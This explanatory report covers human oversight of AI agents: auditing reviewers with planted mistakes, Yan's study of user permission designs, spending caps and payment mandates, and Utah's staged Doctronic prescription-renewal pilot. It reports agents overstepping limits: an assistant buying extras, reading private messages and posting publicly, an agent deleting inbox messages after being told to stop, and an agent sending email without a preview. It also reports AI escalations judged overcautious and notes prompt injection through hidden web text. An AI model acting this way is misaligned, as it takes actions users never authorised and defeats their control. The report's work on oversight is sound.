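| Pattern in the log | Possible problem | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews get faster but the approval rate stays the same | Staff have stopped reading | They have become quicker with practice |
| Complicated cases take no longer than simple ones | Staff skim everything | The screen summarises complicated cases well |
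| Edits and rejections become rare | Staff accept whatever the AI proposes | The AI has improved |
| Staff don't open extra records for large refunds | They have stopped asking questions | The screen already shows those records |

To find out which explanation is right, the shop needs an expert to reinvestigate some of the cases, preferably without knowing what the AI or the employee decided. Suppose staff review 2,000 proposals in a month, approve 1,940 and change 60. The expert investigates all 60 changes and finds that 50 corrected a mistake and 10 replaced a correct decision with a wrong one. The expert also investigates 388 randomly chosen approvals and finds 20 wrong, which suggests that about 100 of the 1,940 approvals were wrong. The AI therefore made about 150 mistakes, and staff caught a third of them. Staff also wrongly changed about 0.5% of the AI's correct decisions. The shop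 can use both figures in the break-even formula instead of guessing.

This method works poorly when mistakes are rare. If only 0.1% of the approvals were wrong, a sample of 388 would probably contain none. The shop can then plant mistakes among the real cases, such as refunds that the AI got wrong in the past, with the customers' details changed. The software has to stop planted cases before they take effect, so that approving one doesn't send anyone money. Hsu and colleagues recommend periodic tests of this kind, with the same safeguard.

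The planted mistakes should vary in difficulty. Anthropic used only clearly dangerous commands, so its test could not show how people deal with subtly dangerous ones. The shop could plant one refund for the wrong amount, which anyone who read the form would notice, and another where the photograph shows a different pair of shoes. If staff miss the wrong amount, they probably aren't reading the form. If they catch it but miss the shoes, they may need better training or a larger photograph.

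If staff catch 100 of 200 planted mistakes, their true detection rate is probably between 43% and 57%. Ten tests are far too few to judge one employee, since someone who normally catches half of the mistakes will catch three or fewer about one time in six. Planting many mistakes also makes reviewers more alert, so the results may overstate how many mistakes they normally catch. The shop can avoid this by planting mistakes rarely, or it can keep testing permanently and benefit from the extra alertness. Either way, it should tell staff that it runs these tests, but not when.

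A shop with an automated check should test it on the same planted mistakes. The important result is the number of mistakes that only the staff catch. That number was six in Anthropic's experiment, but refund staff who can phone the customer might catch many more.

### Setting workload limits

Reviewers can't catch mistakes if they have no time to look for them. Suppose a careful refund review takes four minutes. An employee who spends six hours a day on reviews can finish 90. If the manager assigns 300, each gets 72 seconds, and the shop needs more staff or fewer reviews because no training or warning message will make up the difference.

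Even with enough time per case, attention may decline over the day. The shop can compare how many planted mistakes staff catch in their first hour and in later hours, and schedule breaks before the rate drops. It shouldn't simply copy the figure of 50 requests from Anthropic's experiment, because refunds take longer to judge than commands and vary more. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends moving people between tasks and dividing long periods of high-stakes oversight among several people. It suggests responding to missed test cases with a break, a change of task or retraining.

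Targets can undo all this. Staff who are rewarded for the number of cases they close have a reason to approve quickly, while staff who are rewarded for rejections will reject valid refunds. A minimum review time will teach staff to leave the screen open while they do something else. The paper warns that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to assess performance. The shop can reduce this risk by reporting results for the team and using them to change workloads and screens.

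### When the customer is the reviewer

Operators can't test customers as freely as they can test employees. If a travel service showed the mother a wrong date to see whether she noticed, it could block the payment, but she might still lose time and would have good reason to distrust the service. The service could instead test the confirmation screen on paid volunteers or on customers who have agreed to take part. But volunteers spending someone else's money may be less careful than real customers, as Anthropic's testers may have been.

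The service can also look for missed mistakes in its own records. If many customers confirm a flight, cancel within an hour and rebook the same route for another date, the confirmation screen isn't showing the date clearly enough. Quick confirmations are harder to interpret, because a customer who has just chosen the flight may need only a second to recognise it. The service could compare them with confirmations of flights the agent chose, which should take longer if customers are checking.

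### What to do when approval is a formality

If reviewers still miss most of the planted mistakes after the operator has cut their workload and improved the screen, the operator should treat the agent as if it were acting without prior approval, under the rule proposed by Hsu and colleagues, even though somebody still clicks a button. The operator should then ask whether it would let the agent act alone with its present error rate and powers. If not, it can lower the agent's spending cap, delay payments so that customers can cancel, or withdraw the service until it has an effective review process.

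Hsu and colleagues point out that an agent with no approval step can be safer than one that relies on an inattentive reviewer, provided that the agent can halt and limit the damage by itself and the operator has tested those safeguards. An operator with an ineffective review may never build them because it believes its staff will catch the mistakes. It may also be telling regulators that a person is involved in its decisions, and in Europe and California its approval log could be evidence that the involvement wasn't meaningful.

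## Choosing how users give permission

An operator can let customers control an agent in three ways. The agent can ask before every action. An AI model can let routine actions through and ask the customer about the rest. Or the customer can set standing rules in advance, such as "never spend money", for software to apply. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that standing rules blocked the least overreach of the three. Their appeal is that customers decide once, before the requests pile up, which should reduce approval fatigue.

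### A simulated day with 18 actions

In August 2026, Yan paid US residents from outside the software industry $10 each to supervise an AI assistant through one simulated day, and analysed results from 113 of them. The assistant sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished the travel plans. These tasks required 11 of its 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven overreached, as the assistant tried to phone the airport, add $12 of travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old work timesheet, read bank transactions, read private messages and post publicly that the user was travelling.

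All participants saw the same plain descriptions of 18 actions. One group approved or refused each action. For another group, a model (Claude Sonnet 5) had already approved eight, and participants decided the other ten. A third group first chose whether to allow, be asked about, or never permit each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and opening private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

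| | Approve every action | Model passes routine actions | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% (97 of 245) |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approving every action, with an uncertainty range of 8 to 32 points. They also blocked about 14 points less than the model-based design, but that difference was no longer reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The time savings from rules could also be due to chance. Yan expects them to grow with longer use, since people set the rules only once.

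None of the designs blocked much of the required work. Participants who approved every action allowed 94.1% of the required ones, and those with the model allowed 96.9%. Completion was also high under standing rules, although "never" rules stopped 11 of the 385 required actions.

The model-based design blocked roughly as much overreach as asking users to approve every action, with eight fewer requests. This slightly overstates the model's performance, because it had flagged all seven overreach actions, whereas Claude's automated check missed 17% in a test on real cases. Even with perfect flagging, participants approved 46% of the overreach. If the software had refused everything the model flagged, it would have blocked all seven actions, but also three required ones, including the ride to the airport.

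### Why people approved more under their own rules

The participants who set rules mostly left decisions for later, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 chose "ask" for all four categories. As a result, they were asked during the day about 199 of the 245 overreach actions, and they approved two thirds of those requests (133). Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

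This explains why the rules didn't block much by themselves, but not why people then approved so many requests. Participants who had to approve every action let through only 40% of the same seven. One reason may be that people with a "never" rule weren't asked, which left the more permissive ones to answer, but that can't be the whole explanation. Of the 31 people in the rules group whom the assistant asked about the lounge pass, 19 approved it. Even if the four who weren't asked had all refused, 54% of the group would have bought it, compared with 32% of those who approved every action. Perhaps people who have just written rules assume that whatever they are still asked about is acceptable, but this can't be tested with Yan's data.

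Participants also changed their minds. In 56 cases of overreach, they had said before the simulated day that the assistant should never take a similar action, but later set an "ask" rule. They approved the overreach in 24 of those cases.

Every action involving private information was overreach, yet 23 participants chose "ask" for that category and only 10 chose "never". If all 35 had chosen "never", the share of overreach blocked would have risen from 39.6% to 54.3%, about the same as with the model, and no required action would have failed. But participants couldn't have known that when they set the rule, and the household from the earlier examples couldn't choose "never" because its agent needs the clinic login to renew the prescription.

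Yan defines overreach by the assigned task, not by what the user would have liked. Of the participants who saw every action, 88% approved the assistant's call to the airport, and some may have found it helpful. The pattern remains when that call is left out, with participants approving 32% of the other overreach requests when they saw every action, 40% with the model and 61% under their own rules.

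The groups were small, and Yan did not assign everyone at random. After the first wave, the rules group had only 16 usable participants, so Yan recruited more people for that group alone. The later recruits did not create the result, because standing rules did even worse in the first wave alone, blocking 25 points less than approving every action (with a margin from 10 to 40).

The simulation is a bigger limitation because the lounge pass cost participants nothing. Someone paying $25 of their own money might refuse it. This affected all three groups, so it casts more doubt on the percentages than on the ranking. The ranking could still change over time, because participants took about 11 minutes on average, which is too short for habits to form. Someone who answers 18 requests a day for months may stop reading them, and requiring approval for everything could then become the weakest design.

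Participants reported a high sense of control under all three designs, so an operator that judges its permission settings by customer satisfaction would not notice that one design allows more overreach than the others.

### Objecting to errors or to not being asked

Although people approved so much overreach, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) found in *Assistant or Actor?* that participants objected strongly when an agent acted without asking. The researchers had 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech carry out five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files and send email, and rate each task from 1 to 5.

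| Task | How well it went | Trust in the agent | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days of work | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student. All 20 students raised this, and 18 wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that users regret an action they had not authorised even if the agent did it well. The researchers had designed the assignment check as the task with the highest stakes, yet students felt the least need for approval there. The agent only named the file to submit, so the student still had to submit it.

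The study is weaker evidence that people object more when an agent exceeds its authority than when it makes an error. The task was to have the agent draft and send an email, so sending it was within the instructions. One student conceded this but still expected the agent to stop for a review. Students also thought the email task had gone worst, so some may have objected to the email's content. They all did the tasks in the same order and used the same agent, which shows no previews. Researchers could separate the two complaints by having the agent send a flawed email that some users had approved, and a good email without asking other users.

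Some actions surprise users but don't need an approval step. In the planning task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file on the computer without telling them. A one-line notice would probably have satisfied them.

Yan's participants and the students had different experiences, but their reactions are compatible. People want the agent to ask them, and they often say yes when it does. Customers value a preview before an email goes out, so it is worth having. To prevent overreach, an operator needs limits that still work when customers say yes too easily.

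### Limits that software enforces

Telling an agent to be careful does not create such a limit. Yan describes an AI safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. A limit is more dependable if it is enforced by separate software that the agent has to go through, such as the payment system.

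| Tool | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Large losses | The wrong item at an acceptable price |
| List of approved sellers | Payments to fake or unfamiliar shops | The wrong item from the right shop |
| Delay before the action | Mistakes that somebody notices in time | Mistakes that nobody looks for |
| Undo | Lasting harm from reversible actions | Anything that people have already seen or used |
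| Signed payment mandate | Purchases outside the signed conditions | Poor choices within them |

A spending cap needs to cover the total as well as each purchase. With only a limit of $100 per purchase, an agent that makes 20 purchases in a day can spend $2,000. A weekly budget of $150 would prevent this. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), financial technology companies are building cards for agents with authority ranging from a single transaction to a recurring budget. A single-use card would suit the flight, and a recurring budget would suit the groceries. PYMNTS also points out that an agent can stay within a card's limit and still exceed its purchasing authority. Yan's assistant did this with the $12 insurance.

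Operators can combine spending caps with lists of approved sellers. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that the payment processor FIS has called for agents' virtual cards to include both. A list protects the family if hidden text on a web page directs the agent to a criminal's shop, but it protects them less on a marketplace, where one approved name may cover thousands of independent sellers. Cross also describes Agent Profiles, a Walmart feature planned for November 2026, in which customers can set spending limits or require approval before a purchase. Yan's results suggest that many customers would choose approval, but that spending limits would protect them better.

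With a delay, the agent announces what it will do and goes ahead unless the customer cancels, which makes the customer a human on the loop. Yan recommends a short countdown for reversible actions. A delay before an irreversible action is useful only if the customer is likely to see the notice, so an operator shouldn't send it at 3 a.m. with a deadline of 3.15. Waiting can also hurt the customer if a fare rises or a concert sells out.

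Undo lets users reverse an action after the AI has taken it. Delight AI's *The AI Permission Curve* (2026) reports that 57% of 1,001 US consumers surveyed named undo as what would most make them trust an AI. Delight AI sells AI tools to companies, but the finding is plausible. How much undo protects people depends on the action. In Yan's simulated day, a recycle bin would have made deleting the timesheet harmless. Taking down the public post would have helped only before the wrong person read it, and nothing could have undone the reading of the private messages.

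### Writing standing rules that decide something

Standing rules can also work as limits if they settle cases in advance. Yan's four categories were so broad that "ask" was often the sensible choice. Allowing all spending would mean accepting the lounge pass, but forbidding it would also block the ride to the airport. A rule such as "Pay for rides up to $40 that I asked for, and never buy extras" would have settled both cases without a permission request.

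Few customers will write such rules unprompted, so the software could suggest them. Yan proposes that when someone repeatedly approves messages to the same person, the software should offer to send that person messages without asking, while still asking about new recipients. For groceries, the operator could suggest a rule only for products that the family has approved and then kept, since people may approve a purchase just because they are tired of being asked. Yan also recommends showing customers, before they choose "ask", which actions they would have to review and how often.

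The software must also recognise which rule applies. Yan set this by hand in the experiment, but separately built a program that used a language model to sort an agent's tools by their consequences. In a simulation with a "never" rule for each kind of action, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. A rule that forbids deleting files is therefore safer if the agent also has no permission to delete them.

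### Signed payment mandates

The mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) combine several of these limits. For a purchase made while the customer is away, the protocol works as follows:

1. The agent drafts a mandate, which sets out the conditions for the purchase.
2. A screen that the AI does not control shows the mandate to the customer, who signs it, for example with a fingerprint.
3. The agent chooses the goods, and the shop signs the resulting order.
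4. The shop checks the order against the mandate, and the payment provider checks the amount and the payee. Either can refuse.

Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry association, explains that the mandate is "open" while it contains only conditions and "closed" once it is tied to a particular order. A customer who is present can approve the closed mandate directly, which is ordinary human review that leaves a better record.

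The conditions can specify shops, acceptable items, a price range, a total budget, how often the agent may buy and when it may pay. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker. Conventional code checks the conditions, so text hidden on a web page can't override them. A deceived agent may still make a bad purchase, but only one that meets the conditions. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows. If an order is unclear, the shop can require the customer to come back and confirm it.

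A mandate protects the user only against purchases that its conditions rule out. Suppose the mother signs a mandate for one ticket from a named airline at up to $400. The agent could still buy a ticket for the 15th at $380, because the protocol's date condition applies to the day of payment, not the day of travel. To prevent this, the mandate would have to list the acceptable flights, or the operator would have to define a new kind of condition, which the protocol permits. A mandate can replace dozens of approvals with one, but the mother still has to read it, because the agent writes the first draft. If the draft lists flights on the 15th and she signs without reading it, the order will pass every later check.

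In a dispute, a mandate also shows the bank what the shopper authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes banks that lack this information, although they can see what the agent spent.

Operators can't yet rely on mandates everywhere. Google has donated the Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance and released version 0.2, which added support for purchases made while the customer is absent. A FIDO Alliance group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is using the protocol as a basis for common specifications. The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that 0.2 is a pre-release number and that such standards are at an early stage. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) reports that each retailer still decides whether to let agents in.

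### Groceries, the flight and the prescription

The family can do without almost all approvals for groceries. It could let the agent spend up to $150 a week at one supermarket on products the agent has bought before, and have the agent send a list of the order a few hours before the shop packs it. The agent would ask only before buying a new product or exceeding the spending limit. If a child has a nut allergy, these limits are not enough, because a substitute biscuit that contains nuts may cost the same and come from the same shop. The family would need to forbid substitutions or have someone read the label on any substitute before the child eats it.

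The agent should ask the mother for approval once, before it buys the flight. It can search and compare freely under a rule that forbids extras such as insurance and seat upgrades. It then shows her the date, price and refund terms on one screen, and her approval covers that flight only. A $400 cap would have stopped the $620 ticket even if she had tapped "confirm" without looking. If the airline lets customers hold a fare, the agent can reserve the seat while she checks the date with her sister.

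Spending limits do little in the prescription example because the danger isn't financial. The wrong tablets may cost $10 and come from the family's usual pharmacy. Limits on the request itself are more useful. The operator could let the agent request only the same drug at the same dose, and only when the current supply is nearly finished, so that a faulty agent could not order three months' worth of tablets in a week. It could also block any change of drug or dose, even if the father approves it. These limits would catch an incorrect request, but not a renewal that matches the last one exactly and no longer suits him, perhaps because his kidneys have got worse since the spring. Someone or something has to assess his health to notice that.

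## Removing review in stages: prescription renewals in Utah

In Utah, software may eventually make that assessment without a doctor checking it first. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced a pilot in which an AI from Doctronic, a health technology company, renews prescriptions for chronic conditions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The plan is to withdraw doctors' review in three phases.

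Doctronic needed permission because the law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily waive a state rule for one company to gather evidence. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

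### What the AI may renew

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a drug or change a dose. The original list had 192 entries, from vitamin D to blood thinners. It left out controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. It included common blood pressure drugs such as amlodipine and lisinopril, so if the family lived in Utah, the father could probably apply. He would go through these steps:

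1. He creates a free account and proves his identity through an outside verification service.
2. He photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI matches the name to his identity and reads the drug and dose.
3. The AI checks Surescripts, a network that records which prescriptions pharmacies have filled, for a more recent prescription.
4. The AI asks why he takes the drug, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
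5. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

The AI must escalate if Surescripts shows a different dose, the father's answers conflict, his case is too complex, or he may be having a complication from the drug. He can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI. After a limited number of renewals, he has to see a clinician in person or by video. A renewal costs $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

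These steps could still miss the father's kidney problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) lists information that a full health record may contain but Surescripts lacks: kidney function, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, and notes from a specialist who has stopped a drug. If nobody has told him that his kidneys are worse, he can answer every question truthfully and the AI will find nothing wrong.

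The Office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or arrange a free video appointment. It decided that Doctronic should recommend both but could still renew the prescription if the patient declined and gave a reason. A requirement would have excluded many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The memo also argues that ordinary renewals are often approved with no more information. Doctors covering for a colleague approve batches of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without a doctor's approval. The comparison is fair for a single refill but weaker for someone who renews through the AI for a year, and the memo concedes that missing information matters most in managing chronic disease.

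The memo lists drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring among the exclusions, but it also proposes requiring recent laboratory results for three drugs that prevent blood clots and for the diuretic chlorthalidone, all of which were on the list of drugs eligible for renewal. For the clot-preventing drugs, it also proposes asking patients about bleeding before every refill and requiring a doctor's visit at about day 90. The state has since removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets.

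### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Every prescription carries the name of a licensed doctor, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The company must either have malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure itself, and patients keep their right to sue. But under the agreement, the state will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber of renewals the AI authorised. This protects doctors from blame for decisions they never saw, but it also gives them less reason to watch the AI closely, so the insurance and the right to sue matter more.

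Doctronic's terms of service could have weakened that right. In May the Office found one clause saying the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and another capping damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and its FAQ now states that contracts prohibit companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* cites a commentary by Michelle Mello of Stanford, who found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries.

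### The three phases

Published accounts of the phases disagree. According to Dinsmore, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then a random sample of about 10%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports that the company will check 10% of cases in phase two. Under the original agreement, the 250 are patients in total rather than renewals per drug class, and doctors check every renewal in phase two.

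| Phase | When a doctor reviews | Original agreement | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | First 250 patients | 250 prescriptions in each medication group |
| Two | Afterwards, every renewal | Next 1,000 patients | None listed |
| Three | Afterwards, a sample | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | None listed |

The accounts differ on the first number because the state changed the rule. According to its FAQ, each medication group now advances separately, and the Office must still approve the move to phase two. The FAQ lists no change to phase two, and in April the state told the licensing board that doctors would review renewals soon after the AI issued them. The 10% figure therefore seems to describe phase three.

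Counting by group is a clear improvement. Drugs that prevent blood clots made up five of the 192 entries, so if patients had requested every drug equally often, the original rule would have let these drugs advance after six or seven reviewed renewals. With only six, an error rate as high as 39% could have gone unnoticed. The groups may still be too broad. If they follow the nine classes in the drug list, the cardiovascular group includes both amlodipine and furosemide, a strong diuretic that can disturb the body's salts.

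The agreement also requires Doctronic to measure things such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no thresholds. According to the FAQ, advancing in its clinical pilots usually requires a numeric agreement rate. Without a published figure, outsiders can't tell whether doctors agreeing with the AI 91% of the time would be enough.

### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The table converts the percentages into results for every 100 requests.

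| What the AI did | What the doctors concluded | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (72) | The first doctor agreed | 66 |
| | The first wanted more information, the second approved | 4 |
| | Neither approved on the information available | 2 |
| Passed the case to a doctor (28) | The escalation was appropriate | 19 |
| | The escalation was overly cautious | 9 |

The first doctor therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and one doctor or the other approved 97%. The remaining 3% aren't necessarily errors, because a doctor who asks for a blood test may get a normal result.

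Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals. The company benefits if they agree with its AI, since agreement moves the pilot towards cheaper review, and a $4 fee doesn't pay for much of a doctor's time. The reviewers may have been honest, but they were checking a recommendation instead of deciding the case from scratch, which can lead to automation bias. They also judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered. A doctor who reads the father's answers will miss the kidney problem for the same reason the AI does, so both can agree on the wrong decision.

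A second doctor examined a renewal only when the first had questioned it, so the second opinions could raise the 91% figure but not lower it. To correct this, the state would also need second opinions on a random sample of the renewals the first doctor hadn't questioned. Fierce Healthcare reports that the Office has begun an independent review. It would be most informative if the reviewers had the patients' full health records and didn't know what the AI had recommended.

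The 31% of escalations that doctors judged overly cautious took up patients' time but probably did little harm. The Office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If it does, about nine more requests in every 100 might go through, all of a kind that the AI previously escalated as too doubtful. The earlier record of safe renewals contains none of these cases, so Doctronic should have doctors check them before it issues the renewals, even if the rest of the medication group has advanced.

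After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as no more than "minor-to-moderate" risks. Outside testers who attacked the system found vulnerabilities, though the Office judged that typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The absence of incidents is weak evidence about how the AI would do alone, because doctors could stop any dangerous renewal before it reached the pharmacy.

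The Office also had no robust evidence yet that the pilot helps patients. The potential benefit is large. The memo cites estimates that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, and some patients stop taking theirs because renewing is difficult. To show a benefit, Utah would have to find out whether Doctronic's patients miss fewer doses than similar patients who renew in the usual way.

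### The licensing board's call for a halt

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that patients who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years".

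The state refused the next day in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It said that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care, and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. It added that it could change or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks.

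The reply is a good reason not to stop phase one, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the later phases. If a proper reassessment requires a health record or a blood test, agreement with doctors who had neither doesn't show that the AI can do one. The board's argument also has a weakness, because it compares the AI with careful doctors, while many patients now get a quick signature or run out of tablets. A better test is whether patients who renew through the AI do worse than similar patients who use existing services.

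The state did respond to the complaint about consultation. The board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the Office and comments on new proposals.

### The pilots in late 2026

Seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in phase one. That phase required a doctor to approve every prescription, so the AI had not yet issued any without a doctor's approval. The pilot's first term ended in October 2026. The agreement doesn't renew automatically, so the Office had to decide whether to continue the pilot.

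Utah had meanwhile approved several other pilots:

| Company | What its AI does |
|---|---|
| Legion Health | Renews some psychiatric drugs |
| August AI | Renews existing prescriptions |
| Nolla Health | Diagnoses mild-to-moderate acne and prescribes creams and other topical drugs |
| Expect Fitness | Assesses patients and plans pelvic floor exercises |

Legion's agreement dates from mid-March, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, and the other three pilots joined in October. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that these three could eventually provide care without human review. Nolla's pilot is the first in Utah to let an AI start a treatment. It also begins under doctors' supervision, with three stages of review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to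 issue initial prescriptions*).

Mello had warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny the original received. Each of the October pilots has its own agreement and went through its own medical review, so they are not quite scope creep. But Utah moved from renewing prescriptions to starting them before it had results from a single unreviewed renewal. Acne creams are a sensible place to try this, because a wrong cream usually does less damage than a wrong heart drug and the patient can stop using it. A good record with acne creams would be little evidence that AI could safely start patients on blood thinners.

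### How many clean cases are enough

Even 250 renewals without an error would only show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1.2%, by the 3/n rule given earlier. The rule comes from setting the chance of n cases without an error, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5% and solving for the error rate p.

| Cases without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
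|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 2,400 | 0.125% | 125 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The third row is the break-even error rate from the earlier prescription example. Phases one and two of the original agreement would together produce 1,250 cases, enough to show an error rate below 0.24% if none contained an error. That limit is almost twice the break-even rate, and it applies to all drugs combined. To rule out a serious error rate of one in 10,000 within a 12-month pilot, doctors would have to check 2,500 renewals a month. At $5 each, the checks would cost $150,000 over the full pilot, so finding enough patients may be harder than paying the doctors.

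These limits assume that the reviewers would recognise every serious error. If they can't see patients' kidney results, 30,000 clean reviews can't be used to estimate how often the AI renews a drug that has become unsafe for a patient's kidneys. A few hundred reviews with full health records would be more useful for estimating that rate than thousands without them.

Testing many medication groups separately also makes it more likely that at least one will pass by luck. Suppose there are nine groups and the AI's true rate of serious errors is 1.2% in each. Any one group has only a 5% chance of getting through 250 cases without a serious error, but the chance that at least one of the nine does so is 37%. The state could lower that chance to roughly 5% by requiring about 430 cases without a serious error per group instead of 250.

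Cho and Sun make a similar correction in their method for deciding which AI answers to release, because they also test many possible rules on the same expert checks. They prove that the number of checks needed grows with the inverse square of the margin between the AI's true error rate and the permitted one, so halving the margin takes about four times as many checks. For example, if the limit is 1%, by a standard calculation an 80% chance of approving the AI takes about 2,000 checks if it errs in 0.5% of cases, and about 9,000 if it errs in 0.75%.

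They also prove that no cleverer method can avoid this. Even if an operator chooses which cases the experts see and runs the AI as often as it likes, the AI's own records can't replace expert judgements about whether its answers are right. Doctronic's plan to have another language model review every conversation may catch some mistakes, but it can't supply this evidence. The proof suggests that operators can save work by improving the AI before testing it.

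### Watching the AI after release

In phase three, doctors would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. If the AI handled 1,000 a month, a 5% sample would contain 50. Suppose the AI made a serious error in 0.5% of renewals, an average of five a month. In about 78% of months, the sample would include none of these errors. Doctors would come across one every four months on average, and in that time about 20 patients would have received a wrong renewal.

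As with the faulty booking update, sampling is better at catching a sudden failure. If an update raised the error rate to 10%, a sample of 50 would almost certainly include an error. But if doctors review all 50 on the last day of the month, 100 patients may already have the wrong prescription.

Doctronic could find more errors with the same number of reviews by concentrating on risky renewals, such as those for blood thinners, for patients who take many drugs, and for people who have declined to share their health records. It would still need a smaller random sample to estimate the overall error rate and find unexpected problems. Medication groups with few renewals should have a minimum number of reviews, since 5% of 40 renewals is only two.

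Some errors become visible only later. The father's next blood test might reveal the kidney problem, or another doctor might stop the drug. With patients' consent, Doctronic could compare its renewals with later health records and hospital admissions. The agreement already requires it to report complaints and any harm it learns of, but a patient who feels dizzy may never connect the dizziness with a renewal. Pharmacists' questions could give an earlier warning, and the agreement includes a measure of how often pharmacists escalate.

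### When to advance, pause or go back

The agreement describes how the pilot advances and how either side can end it, but not what would return a medication group to an earlier phase. The Office's FAQ is clearer about delays, stating that a missed benchmark "stops the advance". Rules for going back matter just as much, because if officials can only continue or cancel the pilot, they may tolerate a small problem for too long. Cancelling would also leave patients without a service they have come to rely on.

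An operator could set these rules for each medication group before launch:

| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Move review from before the renewal to just after it | At least 250 clean cases, and reviewers catch most planted mistakes |
| Replace full review with samples | As many clean cases as 3 divided by the highest acceptable error rate |
| Pause unreviewed renewals | One serious error, until the operator knows the cause |
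| Go back a stage | A new AI model, looser escalation rules, or a clear rise in errors |

Moving review from before the renewal to after it requires less evidence than moving to sampling, because a doctor still sees every case. But it is safe only if the doctor can reach the pharmacy before the patient takes the tablets. A review within two hours could achieve that for most people, but one at the end of the week could not. If a single dose of a drug could do serious harm, review should stay before the renewal until there is enough evidence for sampling.

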